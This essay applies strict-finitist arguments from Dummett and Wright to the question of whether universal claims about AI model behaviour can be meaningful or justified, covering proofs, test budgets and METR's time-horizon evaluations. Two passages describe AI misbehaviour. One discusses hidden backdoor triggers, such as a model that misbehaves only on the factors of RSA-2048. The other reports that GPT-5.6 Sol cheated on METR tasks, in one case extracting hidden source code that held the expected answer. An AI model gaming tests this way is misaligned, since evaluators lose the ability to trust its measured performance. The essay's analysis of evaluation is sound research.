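This practicability objection adapts an argument from the philosophy of mathematics. Dummett held that people must be able to show that they understand a statement, and that they cannot do so if the statement could be true without anyone being able to recognise that it was. He concluded that truth must be recognisable at least in principle, as Pataut explains in *Antirealism, Strict Finitism and Structural Rules*. Other philosophers answered that "in principle" is too weak, because nobody can show their understanding by doing something that no one can do in practice. Wright argued in 1982 that Dummett's reasoning leads naturally to strict finitism, though he left open whether strict finitism is correct. Dummett and Wright were writing about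 mathematics, and neither extended the argument to AI models.

### No fact, no justification or no use

The objection could support three conclusions. The strongest is that there is no fact about whether the model is correct on all the prompts, which requires the theory of meaning in the first step. A weaker conclusion is that there may be a fact, but nobody is justified in believing the claim. This needs no theory of meaning, but it assumes that running every prompt is the only way to justify the claim. The third is that the claim is useless even if it is true, which assumes that nobody will ever depend on the prompts that testers did not run.

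People regularly depend on a model's answers to prompts that nobody has tested, much as the owner of Dijkstra's multiplier depended on its results for pairs of numbers that nobody had tried. A bank cannot know in advance what its customers will ask. A universal claim is useful to the bank because it covers any question they ask, but a distributional claim with a low enough failure rate would often be just as useful.

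A universal claim can also be justified by proof, without running every prompt. The proofs about small image classifiers covered far more altered pictures than anyone could run. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, so the conclusion that universal claims can't be justified is close to the truth for the models people use today. But the obstacle is the size and complexity of the model, since the proofs about images succeeded despite a huge number of inputs.

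Nobody could have tested Dijkstra's circuit on every pair in 1970, but a modern machine could. If there is no fact about what people cannot verify in practice, then "this circuit multiplies every pair correctly" had no content in 1970 and has some now, although neither the circuit nor multiplication has changed. A strict finitist could accept this and say that what people can mean depends on what they can do. But then the same sentence about the same model could have content when a rich laboratory says it and none when a poor one does.

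Pataut defends Dummett's original standard, decidability in principle. He argues that without it, we cannot satisfactorily explain how statements about cases too numerous to survey get their meaning. For example, someone who understands "the model correctly adds any two 50-digit numbers" can show that understanding by taking any pair, working out the sum and comparing it with the model's answer. The same ability covers the pairs that nobody will ever pick, so there is no separate meaning to learn for them.

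Some strict finitists would also have trouble stating the objection, because it mentions the number 10^5000. Yamada endorses the criterion in Mawby's dissertation that people should accept a number only if they can intuitively grasp its magnitude. Yamada takes this to mean that someone could write a 0 with that many copies of the symbol for "add one" in front of it. Nobody could write 10^5000 symbols. This difficulty is minor, since the objector can say instead that any attempt to run all the prompts would stop before finishing.

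### Each prompt and all prompts

A tester can run any one of the 10^5000 prompts in a few seconds but cannot run them all. Each prompt is therefore testable in practice, while the full set is testable only in principle. The objection works only if a universal claim requires the full set to be testable in practice.

Wright's account of strict finitism requires only the first. As Yamada explains it, "every number has property F" holds if, whichever number people construct, they could then verify that it has F. Nobody has to verify all the numbers in one lifetime. Similarly, "the model handles every prompt correctly" would mean that anyone who wrote a prompt could then run it and verify that the output was right. That claim is meaningful by the strict finitist's own standard, and a single wrong output would refute it. The objector therefore needs a theory of meaning even stricter than Wright's.

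A claim can have content without being justified. A tester who has verified a million prompts knows about those million, but on Wright's account the claim also covers every prompt that anyone could go on to write. To assert it, a strict finitist needs a general argument, just as everyone else does.

### Proofs and the refusal of induction

A general argument can settle a question when the known calculation would take too long. Kornai's example is whether the 100-billion-digit number from the Columbia conference is prime. The best general test takes about n^6 steps for an n-digit number, which is 10^66 steps here. Even at one step per Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, that would take 1.7 million billion years. But a one-line proof shows that the number is a multiple of 11, and therefore not prime. Kornai thinks that people's limited abilities make ultrafinitism necessary, but he still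 concludes from the proof that there is a fact about whether this number is prime.

An ultrafinitist could reject some proofs about models because they use mathematical induction. Suppose a model keeps a running total, and someone proves that if the total is right after k tokens, it is right after k + 1. An ultrafinitist might still not accept that the total is right after 2^1000 tokens.

For a deployed model with a million-token window, though, the proof needs at most a million steps, and a computer could write them all out. The number of steps depends on the length of the longest prompt, not on the number of possible prompts, which is about 10^5,000,000. Rejecting unrestricted induction therefore threatens such proofs only for the idealised model.

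Refusing to use induction creates difficulties even for people sympathetic to the refusal. Yamada notes that Wright avoided induction when setting out his account and had to assume, without justification, that a statement stays verified once someone has verified it.

Pataut reports that Jacques Dubucs and Mathieu Marion argued in 2004 that a strict reading of Dummett's argument leads to linear logic, in which an argument that uses a premise twice needs two copies of it. This restriction would block the short derivation that 2^1000 is feasible, much as a ban on lemmas would. But a proof that uses a premise a million times would need only a million copies, which a computer can supply.

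### Proofs that nobody can read

A proof can itself be too long for anyone to check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than 1,000 hours of computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it from beginning to end, and nobody could do that with this one. He argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on a computer much as a physicist relies on an instrument, and that mathematicians had therefore begun to admit experimental evidence into proofs.

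Proofs about neural networks raise the same problem, since a verification tool may split one question into more cases than anyone could read. If Tymoczko is right, these proofs rest partly on observation, as tests do.

The usual reply is that people do not need to survey a formal proof if they can survey the small program that checks it, such as Lean's kernel. The core of another checker, HOL Light, is about 400 lines long. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem, written formally so that a similar program could check it. Readers of that proof have to trust a short program and the computer that runs it, and engineers can test both on thousands of other proofs.

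This does not entirely answer Tymoczko, because nobody follows the checker's run step by step. But a mathematician who fills 100 pages with calculations also relies on memory and on the written record staying unchanged. As a proof gets longer, a human reader becomes much more likely to miss an error, while the doubt that remains with a small checker hardly grows.

Surveyability also depends on which proof of a theorem someone has, although the theorem's truth does not. At ten seconds a line, reading the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would take more than five years without a break. In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. If that is right, someone could read every line in about five working weeks, although following the argument would take longer.

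### Prompts that nobody can find

The claim that each prompt can be tested is weakest for inputs that nobody can construct. Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only on the factors of RSA-2048. Anyone who knew the digits could type that prompt, but a random guess among the primes of the right size has about one chance in 10^305 of being a factor.

It is unclear whether a strict finitist should count this as a prompt that someone could write. Wright's account requires that people could construct the numeral, and anyone can write a 309-digit number. If a lucky guess counts, then even by the strict finitist's standard it is a fact that the model misbehaves, since someone could type the right digits and run the model once to see it. If a lucky guess does not count, "this model behaves well on every prompt that anyone could write" is true until someone factors the number. Factoring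 the number would not change the model's weights, so this second reading is a poor guide to whether the model is safe.

The conclusion that nobody is justified in calling the model safe is much better supported here, because no feasible number of tests would find the prompt and nobody has a method for proving that a large model contains no such trigger. Whether the trigger matters in practice depends on whether someone already knows the factors.

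The idea that there is no fact is most plausible for a model that misbehaves only on a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeroes. If the text must fit in the model's context window, an intuitionist would say that it definitely exists or definitely does not, since a finite search would settle the question. On Wright's account, "there is such a text" holds only once someone has constructed one, and nobody has. A tester does not have to resolve this disagreement, because anyone who found such a trigger in the weights would have good reason to reject the model whether or not the text exists.

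### Where a test plan stops

Every test plan stops at some number of tests. Yet if a laboratory can run n tests, it seems that it can also run n + 1. Repeating that step, as in Wang's paradox, would imply that the laboratory could run 10^5000 tests.

With a fixed budget, the premise that one more test is always affordable is false. At one cent a test, $100,000 pays for exactly ten million tests. The premise seems true because one more test would make almost no difference. After ten million passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three in ten million, and another pass would lower it by only 3 × 10^-14.

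Strict finitists have a better reason to accept the corresponding premise about writing numbers. Yamada gives Wright's condition as the claim that if people can construct expressions for two numbers, they can also construct expressions for their sum and product. That is reasonable for expressions, because "m × n" takes barely more ink than m and n separately. The same claim about tests would be unreasonable, since two laboratories that can each run a million tests cannot run a million million between them. So anyone can write 10^5000 in a few characters, but nobody could run that many tests.

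Adding one token to the length of the prompts multiplies their number by 100,000. Yang and colleagues proved exponential test lengths for some transformers, which makes the number of tests grow even faster. Suppose a program of size s has a sufficient test length of 2^s binary symbols. At size 5, the tester needs every string of up to 32 symbols, which takes about two and a half hours at a million tests a second. At size 6, the limit is 64 symbols and the tests take more than a million years. Both lengths are finite, so both programs are testable in principle, but only the smaller one is testable in practice.

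A budget sets a clear limit on testing, but only for one tester at one time, and it can't be used to judge whether the tests are sufficient for their purpose. A risk target can, because the rule of three converts it into a number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs three million tests without a failure, which cost $30,000 at a cent each. For one in a billion, the cost is $30 million. A developer with $100,000 then has to raise more money, find another kind of evidence or accept a higher risk. But risk targets work only for distributional claims.

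The polynomial-time standard that Gorbow and Linnebo favour is useful for judging whether a method will still work as models grow, and it correctly identifies the exponential test length as a bad sign. It is much less useful for deciding whether to run a particular set of tests. Testing every string for the program of size 5 takes an afternoon, even though the method's running time grows faster than exponentially.

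### METR's longest tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reached a practical limit of this kind. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is the time a human expert takes. METR runs each model six times on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

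chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. If b = 1, its horizon is 9 hours, and if b = 0.5, it is 81 hours. Results on other short tasks give some information about b, but only longer tasks can show whether the curve continues as predicted.

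Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it can do, to set an upper bound on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Very few of METR's tasks are long enough to measure the strongest models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR (2026) said in a March post on sources of error that none takes more than 30 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

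Even if a model passed five long tasks chosen at random, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 45% of such tasks. Running each task several times does not help much, because a model often gets the same result every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

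More long tasks would help, but METR times most of its tasks by hiring skilled people to do them. Timing 300 tasks of 16 hours each would take 4,800 hours of work, more than two years for one full-time expert, even if every attempt succeeded. Passing all 300 would show only that a model fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of that length. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success, partly because doing so would require many more tasks.

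The choice of tasks and curve also affects the result. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a further problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

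| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but instead based this on extrapolating the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

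There may be no fact about whether GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 270 hours, because nobody has specified which 270-hour tasks the claim covers or whether exploiting a bug counts as success. If someone settled both questions, the claim would be definite even if testing it were impractical.

METR has since extended its suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. No automatic test could have made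 that judgement, so the number of such tasks METR can use depends on how much time its researchers have to read the answers.
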